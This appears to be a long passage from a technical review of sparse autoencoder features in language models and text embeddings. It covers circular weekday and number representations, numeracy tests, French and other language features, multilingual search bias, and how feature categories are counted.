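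*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs handle quantities that vary smoothly, such as age or temperature. Language models often arrange the values of such a quantity along a curve. A small group of features can describe the whole curve if they all vary together along it, or each feature can cover one stretch, which the researchers call tiling.

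In artificial data built from known curves, the SAE came closest to using one small group of features per curve when a moderate number of features were active. With too few active, it scattered the curves across unrelated groups, and with too many, it used redundant features. In language models, the researchers found a mixture of the two solutions, with needlessly narrow features on some stretches and several redundant ones on others. A feature for "12 or 13" seems to cover one short stretch of such a curve, though nobody has shown that Contra arranges numbers this way. If it does, raising that feature alone could move an embedding off the curve instead of along it, which would make the edit unreliable.

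### Weekdays in a circle

Weekdays show why some ordered values need more than one dimension. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are furthest apart, although Monday follows Sunday. A circle solves this with two coordinates. If n numbers the days from 0 to 6, they are:

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* uses SAEs to search for such structures. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. An SAE tends to represent such a feature with many dictionary entries that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

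Three groups of features in GPT-2 formed circles, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the 20th century. They ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The years formed a circle even though 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900, so a circular arrangement does not prove that the model treats a quantity as cyclic.

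The researchers then asked three models questions such as what day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. To test whether Llama and Mistral use their circles, the researchers moved one day's vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's.

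The circle also shows how a feature for two neighboring days could arise. A feature that points at Wednesday on a circle of radius 1 has a raw score of 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and below zero for the other days. A feature that points midway between Wednesday and Thursday scores 0.90 for both and only 0.22 for Tuesday and Friday. Its label would be "Wednesday or Thursday", which has the same form as Lee's "12 or 13".

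It is less clear whether points between the days on the circle represent times. The 2024 paper found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's vector towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

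Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the model used these positions to represent the time of day. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle, calculated from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. As they moved the vector steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in seven steps. Weekdays therefore seem to be seven separate states arranged in a circle, and one feature per weekday may describe them fairly well. They note that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, so the result may not extend to weights or prices.

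### Digits and magnitude in language models

Language models also seem to combine circles with magnitude when they represent ordinary numbers. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarizes two earlier findings. Zhou and colleagues found that models represent numbers with waves of different frequencies, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they place numbers on a helix, which the models use for addition. The simplest helix with a period of 10 gives the number n three coordinates:

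(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The n coordinate represents magnitude. The other two repeat every ten numbers, so they have the same values for 21, 31 and 101. A feature that pointed to their position on the circle would be active on all numbers that end in 1. The test of the "21" feature should therefore include "There were 31 fatalities."

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like representations of numbers in ordinary sentences, across six models from three families. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds the waves in every model it examines, but finds linearly separable representations only with some training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimizers. A linear probe may therefore fail even where the waves are present.

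Researchers disagree about how much of this structure reflects magnitude and how much reflects digits. Levy and Geva found a separate circle for each decimal digit, which could make number vectors look ordered by size even without a single representation of magnitude. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares the two explanations and finds that differences in the logarithm of the number account for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between number vectors, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits.

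Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with numerical distance on a logarithmic scale and with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into the other. Numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. The share for edit distance rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as text and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers. A feature for 21 could likewise represent both the string and the quantity, in proportions that depend on the sentence.

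A number's role also affects how well a probe can recover its size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe on Mistral 7B explained over 99.8% of the variation in log magnitude on artificial prompts, but only 51% on text from research papers. Numbers have many more roles in research papers than in the artificial prompts, and the study attributes part of the near-perfect result to overfitting to fixed prompt formats.

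### Numeracy tests for text embeddings

A text embedding has to represent a number in the same vector as the rest of the sentence. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions about finance. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For example, the answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" gave an investor's stake as either 20% or 5%. A model was correct if it embedded the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one.

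Accuracy averaged 54% across all models and number formats, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how much the format affected the results for four of the models.

| Model | One digit, as in 8 | Four digits, as in 3035 | Tenths, as in 0.8 | Percentages, as in 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 53% | 50% | 53% | 54% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 51% | 51% | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 63% | 52% | 69% | 70% |
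| NV-Embed-v2 | 62% | 49% | 74% | 67% |

Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of significant figures rose. The number of significant figures cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy, because 8 and 0.8 both have one significant figure, yet the OpenAI model that O'Neill and colleagues used scored 51% on one and 68% on the other. Writing numbers as words helped most models slightly.

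An embedding can contain magnitude even if the model scores near 50%. The models did markedly better on questions with a "more than" threshold than on those with a "less than" threshold. A model that always placed the larger number closer to the question would get every "more than" question right and every "less than" question wrong, for an average of 50%. Its embeddings would contain magnitude, but their cosine similarity would not reflect the condition in the question.

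Deng and colleagues also showed that the rest of a sentence can reduce a number's effect on the embedding. They put every number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and embedded the sentences with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Sentences with neighboring numbers had cosine similarities close to 1, higher than those between the numbers alone. An SAE gains little from a feature for such a small difference. A number should have more influence on the embedding of a short sentence, which may be why the two published sentences for Shin and Kim's "21" feature are only four and five words long.

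### Meters, liters and matching digits

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) later tested more directly whether embeddings preserve numerical distance. It embedded lengths, weights, volumes and times with 24 models and checked, for example, whether "2 meters" was closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models got 68% of these comparisons right on average, and the best model got 75%. E5-large-v2, the model used for Shin and Kim's dictionary, got 70% right, so its embeddings retain some information about magnitude.

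However, shared characters often mattered more than value. In the two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, 2.5 meters was more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. When they embedded random numbers without units, similarity followed the text of the numbers more closely than their values in 19 of the 24 models. For pairs of whole numbers in E5, the rank correlation was 0.45 with character overlap and 0.33 with numerical closeness. The "21" feature therefore more likely responds to the digit string than to the value, but only the test with "twenty-one" can show whether this is correct.

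The two correlations overlap because numbers with similar values often share digits. Triplets that Marjieh and colleagues designed for language models would separate them better. For example, 331 differs from 231 in one digit but by 100 in value, and from 357 in two digits but by only 26 in value. An embedding that places 331 closer to 231 than to 357 reflects similarity in digits rather than in value.

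Opitz and Michail also trained a linear probe to give more weight to the coordinates that encode magnitude. On new comparisons, it raised E5's accuracy from 68% to 74%, the largest gain of any model. The average gain was under two points. E5 therefore contains some magnitude information that cosine similarity underuses, and an SAE might find it. Grouping number features by direction, as in the weekday study, would be a better way to look for it than reading their labels one by one.

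Different training can make search models more sensitive to numbers. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) worked with ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token and scores a document by adding up the best match for each query token. A condition such as "over 500 GB" supplies only one or two of these matches, and the vectors for "2,000" and "20,000" can be nearly indistinguishable. Fujimaki and Kato trained the model to give important numbers more weight and to place documents that meet a condition closer to the query than documents that violate it. On financial and medical searches, this worked substantially better than ordinary fine-tuning. A dictionary trained on such a model might contain more features for magnitude, though a single-vector embedding would still have less room for them.

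### Dates

The digits in a date also have a role and an order. *TEMPS* (2026), which proposes embeddings for time, points out that the language models underlying most search embeddings are not trained to make temporal distinctions. Some expressions depend on information outside the sentence. Interpreting "earlier this year" requires the publication date, and interpreting "five years from now" requires both that date and arithmetic.

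A match in time also often works in only one direction. A report about 1994 answers a query about the 1990s, but a general history of the 1990s may not answer a query about 1994. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this difference.

A feature labeled "the 1990s" could represent the decade or only the digits "199". If it represents the decade, it should be active on "the nineties" and perhaps on "the decade after the Berlin Wall fell", but not on "The hall seats 199 people."

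## Language and code features: French, JavaScript and web addresses

A feature for French should be easier for an SAE to learn than one for the number 21, because the language of a sentence affects nearly every word, while a number takes up one or two. Lee's gallery lists four features under natural and code languages: text written in French, anime or Japanese game references, JavaScript and jQuery snippets, and web addresses.

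### An English passage in broken French

Lee set the feature "Written in French language" to 2.0 on his passage about software for clearer thinkers, and his decoder turned the passage into two sentences of broken French. They include the English word "theory", the nonexistent word "accompagners" and a wrong article in "le creation". The French is still about research, software, knowledge and creative work, but it no longer mentions the future, interfaces or dreamers, and it adds game theory, literature and realistic lessons.

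Lee was surprised that a single direction could encode such a precise translation, especially as Contra's training text was mostly English. But the direction only has to make the decoder write French, since the French vocabulary can be in the decoder and the subject can come from the rest of the embedding. The edit shows that Contra's embeddings have such a direction, and that the decoder can use at least part of an English text's content when it writes in French.

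It does not show that the embedding stores language and content separately. If it did, every embedding x would be the sum of a content vector and a language vector v. The difference between a French sentence and its English translation would then be the same for all sentences:

x(French) − x(English) = v(French) − v(English)

One edit of one passage can't show whether this difference is constant. Lee's result suggests that language and content are partly mixed, because the content changed along with the language. The French direction might also encode subjects that were common in the few French texts in the corpus, or the decoder might be too poor at French to express the rest of the content. The passage was also easy, because many of its words, such as "representation", "machine" and "interfaces", look nearly the same in French. A sentence like "The neighbor's dog ate the bread" would be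 harder. A more direct test would embed several hundred sentences and their translations with a multilingual model and measure how much the difference varies.

### French, foreign, accented or about France

The feature labeled "Written in French language" could instead respond to any text that is not in English, to accented letters, or to discussion of France. The sentences below would distinguish between these explanations.

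| Test sentence | French | Any non-English text | Accented letters | Talk about France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Le chat dort sur le lit." | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "El gato duerme en la cama." | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "Björn Sjöberg moved to Malmö." | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| "The French president lives in Paris." | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

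If the feature is active on the Spanish sentence, testing it on a Polish or Japanese one would show whether it responds to all foreign text or only to languages related to French.

Lee's edit already provides some evidence. Neither French sentence mentions France, which counts against the last reading. The output was also French rather than Spanish or a mixture, though French may be the foreign language that Contra's decoder handles best.

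Another of Lee's edits confirms that the anime feature represents a topic, although he filed it under languages. When he raised the feature, the passage stayed in English but described knowledge "aided by anime and visual art" and gained a Japanese-sounding name.

No published study seems to have tried such sentences on a feature from a text embedding. The closest comparisons come from language models.

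### From Arabic script to ten parallel languages

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own range of character codes, so the researchers could check the feature against millions of tokens without relying on a label. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the corpus but 81% of those that activated the feature. The share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

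The feature often missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active there instead, much as the "short" feature took over from the one for S. The first feature also responded to Persian and Urdu, which use the same script, so it represents a script rather than a language. A character-based check could not separate French from Spanish, which share an alphabet.

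Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used translations to make this distinction. They ran the same 100 sentences in ten languages through three models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama family. Every language version mentions France equally often, so a feature for France cannot pass as a feature for French. They scored each feature for each language:

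score = mean activation in that language − average of its mean activations in the other nine

In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. However, a high score does not guarantee that a feature belongs to one language, as three invented features show:

| Feature is active on | Mean activation there | Score for French |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 30 | 30 |
| French, Spanish and Portuguese | 40 | 31.1 |
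| All nine languages except English | 40 | 4.4 |

The score rules out a feature for foreign text in general, but it ranks the feature for three related languages above the one for French. This problem occurred in six layers of the smaller Gemma model, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the features respond only to words of their own language. They had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish opening, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more strongly than they did alone, though less than Spanish nouns did, and they activated the feature for their own language less strongly. The nouns were spelled the same in both cases, so spelling and accents cannot explain the change. The effect was larger for French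 nouns than for Korean ones, perhaps because French is closer to Spanish. The test used only five sentences per language, but it is good evidence that these features track the language of a passage as well as its individual words.

### A Thai feature labeled "Thailand"

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, which compares 15 languages in the small model Llama 3.2 1B. To count as specific to a language, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and no other language could reach half of that token share. The last condition would exclude the invented feature for French, Spanish and Portuguese. Of about two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle and late layers.

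Some labels tie a language feature to a country rather than to the language, but these labels are probably too narrow because they come from the feature's strongest examples. According to their labels, one Thai feature marks the word "Thailand", one Portuguese feature marks "Brazil", and two Korean features mark King Sejong and the alphabet he introduced. Yet these features had to be active in nearly every text in their language, and few of those texts can have mentioned Thailand or King Sejong. In tests on new texts, the labels had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, which fits with labels being too narrow.

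Strong examples can also come from the wrong language. A feature selected for Japanese was highly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and one selected for Turkish also marked verb endings in Romance languages. The selection rule counts how often a feature is active, not how strongly, so it cannot exclude such cases.

The features still identify languages well as a group. Andrylie and colleagues classified texts by counting how often each language's features were active, and this performed almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. But the count favors languages with more features, which can cause errors on texts that mix languages.

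### Switching a language off

If a feature matters for French, removing it should make a model worse at predicting French but not other languages. Deng and colleagues removed the part of each internal vector that points along a language's top two features. Prediction errors rose far more in the target language than in the others. Removing the French features barely changed errors in Japanese but raised them in Spanish in some layers, as expected from the shared feature. In some layers, removing both French features together raised French errors more than the two separate removals combined. As with the grammar features in Llama, one feature may partly compensate when the other is missing.

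Andrylie and colleagues got a similar result. When they suppressed their features in all layers at once, most of the damage was to the intended language.

A later paper, *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026), finds such features without translations. It starts with 100 sentences in one language and 100 sequences of random tokens. It keeps the features active in every sentence, except those also active in every random sequence. The

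 discarded features mostly respond to things like punctuation and spaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language.

Testing on random tokens cannot rule out that a feature responds to foreign text in general, because such a feature might also be active on all real French sentences and not on all random sequences. A separate check in five languages provides evidence against this. Each language's top feature was strongly active in its own language and almost inactive in the other four, except for the English feature, which was weak even on English. Removing a language's top two features raised prediction errors only in that language, except that removing the English features had almost no effect.

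Adding a language's features can also make a model write in that language. Wong and colleagues asked models to translate an English sentence without naming the target language, and steered the output by adding the directions of that language's features. Averaged over three models and twelve languages, this combined correct language and translation quality better than the other steering methods they tested, including some that use translations. This is much stronger evidence than Lee's single edit that a few directions can control the language of a text, although it comes from models that generate text rather than embed it.

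### English as the default

English may lack clear features because it is the default. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in these models, which learned mostly from English text. The reason may be simpler in Lee's dictionary. Almost all of his sentences were English, so the SAE's constant offset could represent English, as it could the statement form.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested more directly whether a model handles language and content separately. They found sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another. They then copied the internal vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time.

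In layers 15 and 16, the copied vector switched the output to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and both raised the overlap with the correct English translation by 28.5 points in layer 16, so at this stage the vector supplied a language but no usable content. From layer 17, the vector from the matching sentence worked better than the unrelated one, so content had begun to transfer. The model settled on a particular language other than English only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order, though the steps were less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B.

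Lee's edit lacks this kind of control, which shows the same language switch with different content. But sparse features did not reproduce the switch. Whole vectors put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, while edits to three to seven hand-checked features per layer left the share at 0% to 5%. This may again be because English has few features of its own.

The opposite happened with closely related languages. The directions of 50 features accounted for 91% to 95% of the average difference between prompts for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, whereas 50 random directions in this model would account for about 2%. Yet editing these features or whole vectors changed the output language in at most about 7% of cases. A feature can thus track a language without controlling the output language at that point in the model. Qian and Scherrer edited only one token's vector in one layer at a time, so other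 tokens' vectors may have determined the output language.

### When language crowds out meaning in search

A text generator has to represent which language to write in. For a multilingual search engine, the same information can be a nuisance, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a content vector of length 1 and a language vector of length s, with different contents and languages all at right angles. A Chinese query then has these cosine similarities:

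- with a Chinese passage on an unrelated subject: s² / (1 + s²)
- with an English passage that answers it: 1 / (1 + s²)

When s is greater than 1, the unrelated Chinese passage wins. At s = 1.2, it scores 0.59 and the English answer 0.41.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, found this bias in multilingual-e5-large, a widely used search model. They searched a collection that contained every passage in ten languages. For Chinese queries, 97.7% of the irrelevant passages among the top 20 results were Chinese, although Chinese passages made up a tenth of the collection.

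To reduce the bias, they trained an SAE on the model's whole-text embeddings and looked for features that were active on at least 99.9% of the texts in a language. For each text, they switched off the features that met this threshold only in the text's own language and all those that met it in two or more languages. The table shows the effect on two collections. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when more of the relevant passages appear near the top.

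| Embeddings | Belebele (10 languages) | XQuAD (6 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Rebuilt by the SAE, nothing switched off | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Rebuilt with language features switched off | 0.653 | 0.861 |

The middle row is the control that Shin and Kim's search edits lacked, and it shows that the gain comes from switching features off. For Chinese queries on Belebele, the Chinese share of irrelevant results fell to 40.4%, and the top 20 results contained an average of 6.8 of the 10 relevant passages, up from 2.6. Kim and colleagues report especially large gains for languages with distinct scripts, but script can't be the whole explanation, because on Belebele Chinese rose from 0.340 to 0.695 while Russian, which also has a distinct script, rose only from 0.274 to 0.277.

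These results are the best evidence that a text embedding represents language strongly enough to distort search, but they are weaker evidence for clean features like "Written in French". When the researchers switched off only the features unique to one language, the Belebele score fell to 0.518, below the original score. Each text also had about 3,450 active features, more than three times the number of embedding dimensions. The description is therefore hardly sparse, and many different sets of activations could produce the same embedding.

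Subtracting each language's average embedding is simpler than switching off language features and might work as well. A feature that is active at a similar strength on every Chinese text adds nearly the same vector to all of them, so switching it off resembles subtracting the average Chinese embedding. Kim and colleagues compared their method with a correction that treats all languages alike, but not with subtracting each language's average. This would be a fair baseline, since both methods require knowing the language of each text.

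The method's results also depend on the threshold and the model. Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.5% reduced the Belebele score to 0.087, because it removed features that search needs. With another model, jina-embeddings-v3, the score rose only from 0.540 to 0.543 on Belebele and from 0.741 to 0.756 on XQuAD. Rebuilding the XQuAD embeddings without any edit already gave 0.753.

### JavaScript and web addresses

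Like a human language, JavaScript has its own vocabulary and grammar, but its format also makes it stand out among English sentences. Lee's feature for "JavaScript and jQuery code snippets" could respond to JavaScript specifically, to any code, to symbols such as braces and semicolons, or to programming as a subject.

| Test text | JavaScript | Any code | Code-like symbols | Programming as a subject |
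|---|---|---|---|---|
| `let total = price * 2;` | Active | Active | Active | Perhaps active |
| `def double(price): return price + price` (Python) | Inactive | Active | Active | Perhaps active |
| "{Sighs}; it cost $5 (or £4);" | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| "JavaScript runs in most browsers." | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The mention of jQuery, a JavaScript library whose code is full of dollar signs, makes it plausible that the feature responds to symbols. The feature could also partly mark long, unbroken text. Lee's sentence splitter may have left many snippets whole, since code has few full stops followed by spaces.

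Programming languages and human languages seem to be separable in language models. When Andrylie and colleagues raised the German features in Llama, the model wrote a short Python program with English commands and a German message to the user. This is a selected example, and raising the features further often made the output incoherent. Still, it suggests that "written in German" and "written in Python" can both apply to one text, as a sparse code with several active features would allow.

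The web address feature is easier to test than the JavaScript feature because a search pattern can find nearly all web addresses. One could run the pattern over all 31 million of Lee's sentences and calculate the feature's precision and recall, much as Anthropic's researchers did for Arabic script. The result would not depend on a language model's judgment or a handful of examples.

However, the pattern would not show whether the feature responds to the address itself, because sentences with addresses often also contain phrases such as "click here" or "for more information, visit". A feature for the address itself should be active on a bare address and inactive on "Visit our website for more information". The feature could also be responding to the subject of the website, since a bakery's address may contain the word "bakery". A format feature should be about equally active on addresses of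 bakeries, banks and railways. Lee published no edits with the JavaScript or web-address features, so it is unknown whether raising them makes his decoder write working code or plausible addresses.

### Croatian texts full of emojis

Language and format features are also useful in combination. Jiang and colleagues tested whether token-level features could reveal a hidden link between Croatian and emojis. They had a language model write Croatian texts with many emojis and mixed ten of them into 990 ordinary texts from the Pile. They then looked for pairs of features that often occurred in the same texts but had largely unrelated labels.

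Their measure is called normalized pointwise mutual information. If P(i) and P(j) are the shares of texts with each feature and P(i, j) is the share with both, it is:

log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

The score is 1 if the features always occur together and 0 if they co-occur as often as chance predicts. In a larger test with 10,000 texts, the researchers kept pairs that scored above 0.8. Suppose 50 of these texts are Croatian and all 50 contain emojis. If no other text has emojis, the score is 1. If another 50 texts have them, the score is 0.87, and if another 450 do, it is 0.57, which is too low to keep the pair. The method therefore works best when each feature rarely appears without the other.

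It recovered the link in both the small and the large collection. A language model that read the texts in ten batches of 1,000 and listed correlations was much less reliable. It found the link in none of the batches when 0.2% of the texts were planted, in two at 0.5%, and in one at 1%.

The test counted a feature as a match if its label contained "Croatian", "Russian" or "Slavic", so the result does not show that Llama has a feature for Croatian alone. It also does not show that a text embedding would keep Croatian and emojis separate. Jiang and colleagues used an existing SAE trained on other text, where the two had no special connection. An SAE trained on a collection in which all Croatian texts had emojis could use one fewer active feature by merging the two. A labeler might then simply call the merged feature "Croatian" and miss the link.

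## How common each category is and what changes the mix

Named features for French, "Despite" or the number 21 show that these kinds of feature exist, but not how many of each a dictionary contains. The one published count for search models covers token-level features and sorts them into three types, which don't match Lee's six headings.

### Three types for 32,768 features

Clavié and colleagues looked through their features, settled on three types, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro sort all 32,768 entries of the dictionary.

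| Type | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topical: different words from one domain | More than half | Software development ("junior developer", "source code"); the ancient world ("prehistoric times", "ancient Egyptians") |
| Lexical: one surface form in any context | About a third | "Bridge"; "normal" |
| Narrow semantic: synonyms, inflections or paraphrases of one idea | About 10% | Buying ("can be bought", "your purchase"); football roles ("plays as a striker") |

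The researchers then checked 500 randomly chosen answers and agreed with every one. If Gemini had been wrong about 1% of the features, a sample of that size would have had less than a 1% chance of containing no errors. But the researchers reviewed Gemini's answers instead of sorting the features independently, so they may have accepted its choice in borderline cases such as the football feature. That feature is also active on "highest-paid player", which is not a synonym of "striker", so another reader might call it a small topic.

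The scheme has no type for tone, grammar or language, so the count can't show how common those features are. If the dictionary has a feature for questions or for French, Gemini had to put it under one of the three types. The scheme also has no type for features without a clear meaning, although Lee found many.

Shin and Kim's labeling model chose a category for each feature it labeled, but they don't report how many features fell into each category. Of the 14 features they describe, eight are topics, three are names, and the other three mark quotations, "there is" and the number 21. They picked these examples, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each category is. Even totals would not have covered the whole dictionary, because Shin and Kim labeled only features whose directions overlapped little with the others.

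The choice of categories can change the mix even when the features stay the same. The table places five features under each scheme. Four of the placements are published ("bridge" for Clavié and colleagues, the number 21 for Shin and Kim, and "Despite" and French for Lee), and the rest are guesses.

| Feature | Clavié and colleagues | Shin and Kim | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bridge" | Lexical | Topic | Topic or wording |
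| An opening "Despite" | Lexical | Pragmatic | Wording |
| The number 21 | Lexical | Grammar | Numbers |
| French text | Broad topical, for want of a better type | Grammar or noise | Languages |
| Sarcasm | No suitable type | Pragmatic or noise | Tone |

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many features fall into each of Lee's categories. A count would need two people to independently sort a random sample of features from a whole-text dictionary into the six categories, plus "other" and "no clear pattern". With a sample of 400 features, a category that makes up 10% of the dictionary would come out between about 7% and 13%.

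### Entries, uses and duplicates

A category with few features in the dictionary can still account for many of the features active in a typical text. Suppose a dictionary has 9,000 topic features, each active on 0.1% of texts, and 20 layout features, each active on 25%. Topic features make up 99.8% of the dictionary, but an average text has nine active topic features and five active layout features, so layout accounts for more than a third of the active features.

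Clavié and colleagues found that how often their features are active roughly follows Zipf's law, a pattern in natural language in which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. A few features are active in a very large share of documents, much like "the" or "of". Removing the most active 1% of features lowered the search score by 1%, while removing the most active 10% lowered it by 8.3%. The count by type gives every feature equal weight, so it doesn't show which types are the most active.

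The imbalance was even greater in image-text embeddings, which place pictures and their captions in one space. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs with 4,096 features on four vision-language models. In their example, 512 of the features accounted for 99% of the total activation.

Duplicate labels also complicate counting. Lead authors Nick and Lily mention in a post on an earlier version of the work with Llama's token-level features that 537 features have the same label, "Offensive request from the user". These could represent 537 kinds of request that the labels fail to distinguish, or they could be many near-copies of a few features. They would add 537 to a count of entries but only one to a count of distinct labels.

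### News paragraphs sorted four ways

Another way to compare categories is to test whether a representation can group texts by each of them. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. They then tried to sort the same paragraphs by one property at a time:

1. A language model turned a request, such as grouping the articles by sentiment, into a few key phrases.
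2. The researchers kept only the token-level features whose labels were similar to those phrases, and recorded whether each feature was active in each paragraph.
3. They measured how similar two paragraphs were by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the paragraphs.

For all four properties, the groups matched the intended ones more closely than groups based on ordinary embeddings did. The ordinary embeddings grouped the paragraphs by topic, as did Instructor-Large, an embedding model that accepts a written instruction about what to represent.

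The second step matters because the number of features in each category affects the similarity. Suppose every paragraph has eight active features for its topic and two for its sentiment. A happy and a sad paragraph about football share eight of 12 features, for a similarity of 0.67. A happy paragraph about football and a happy one about banking share two of 18, for a similarity of 0.11. With all the features included, the paragraphs would group by topic. With only the sentiment features, the first similarity becomes 0 and the second becomes 1, so the paragraphs would group by sentiment.

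The result shows that Llama's features carry information about all four properties and that the features' labels are good enough to select it. It is weaker evidence that ordinary embeddings lack this information, because the researchers did not filter those embeddings similarly, for example by projecting them onto the difference between a few happy and a few sad examples.

The paragraphs were also artificial, and a language model asked to write a happy paragraph probably makes the mood obvious. On real Twitter posts, neither the features nor the ordinary embeddings produced groups that matched the human labels for sentiment or emotion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the number of features may again be the cause. If Llama's dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the algorithm may separate different kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

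### "First" and "then" in mathematics solutions

The same method can also find groups that nobody defined in advance. To group 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues used the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". For comparison, they also grouped the solutions with ordinary embeddings and with Instructor-Large, which they prompted to represent the reasoning style.

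The table gives an accuracy and a tightness score for each group. A language model read the descriptions of the three groups and assigned each solution to one of them. Accuracy is the share of a group's solutions that the model assigned correctly, and guessing would score about 33%. Tightness measures how closely a group's solutions cluster in the ordinary embedding space, compared with random groups of the same size. A random group would score about zero, and more negative scores mean tighter groups.

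| Method | Group | Accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Time, distance and speed | 42% | −16.0 |
| Ordinary embeddings | Costs and change | 94% | −45.9 |
| Ordinary embeddings | Counting objects | 98% | −22.4 |
| Instructor-Large | Time and duration | 52% | −15.0 |
| Instructor-Large | Money | 98% | −40.1 |
| Instructor-Large | Counting objects | 88% | −21.6 |
| SAE features | "First" and "then" | 75% | −2.4 |
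| SAE features | "So" and "since" | 55% | −4.2 |
| SAE features | Direct calculation | 73% | −4.3 |

The SAE features grouped the solutions by how people had written them, while both embedding models grouped them by the kind of problem. But the SAE groups reflect connecting words, such as "first", more than ways of reasoning. Two people can reason identically even if only one uses such words, and a text search for the words might find much the same groups.

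The SAE groups' tightness scores are close to zero but probably not zero, because random groups would rarely score below −2. The ordinary embeddings therefore seem to contain a weak trace of these writing habits, or of something that tends to occur with them, such as a type of problem that people usually solve in stages.

Wording had a large effect even without a filter. When the researchers grouped film descriptions by all of Llama's features, descriptions with similar openings were grouped together, such as those starting with "A" or "An", a number, or "The story of". When they used ordinary embeddings instead, the descriptions were grouped mostly by genre and theme.

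Language played a similar role in a more varied collection of chatbot prompts. The researchers made 50 groups with each method and published ten from each. Language partly defined four of the ten SAE groups, such as "What is" questions in German or requests in Russian and Polish, but none of the ten groups from ordinary embeddings.

### A text about a loop and a text in a loop

The search for a "model stuck in repetitive loop" worked because Llama's dictionary has a feature with almost exactly that label. Jiang and colleagues look for features whose labels resemble the query, then rank the texts by how active those features are. The text they found repeats "de la peur et", French for "fear and". An ordinary search compares embeddings, and because the query describes a loop, its embedding was closer to that of a passage about corrupted memory than to that of the repeated French.

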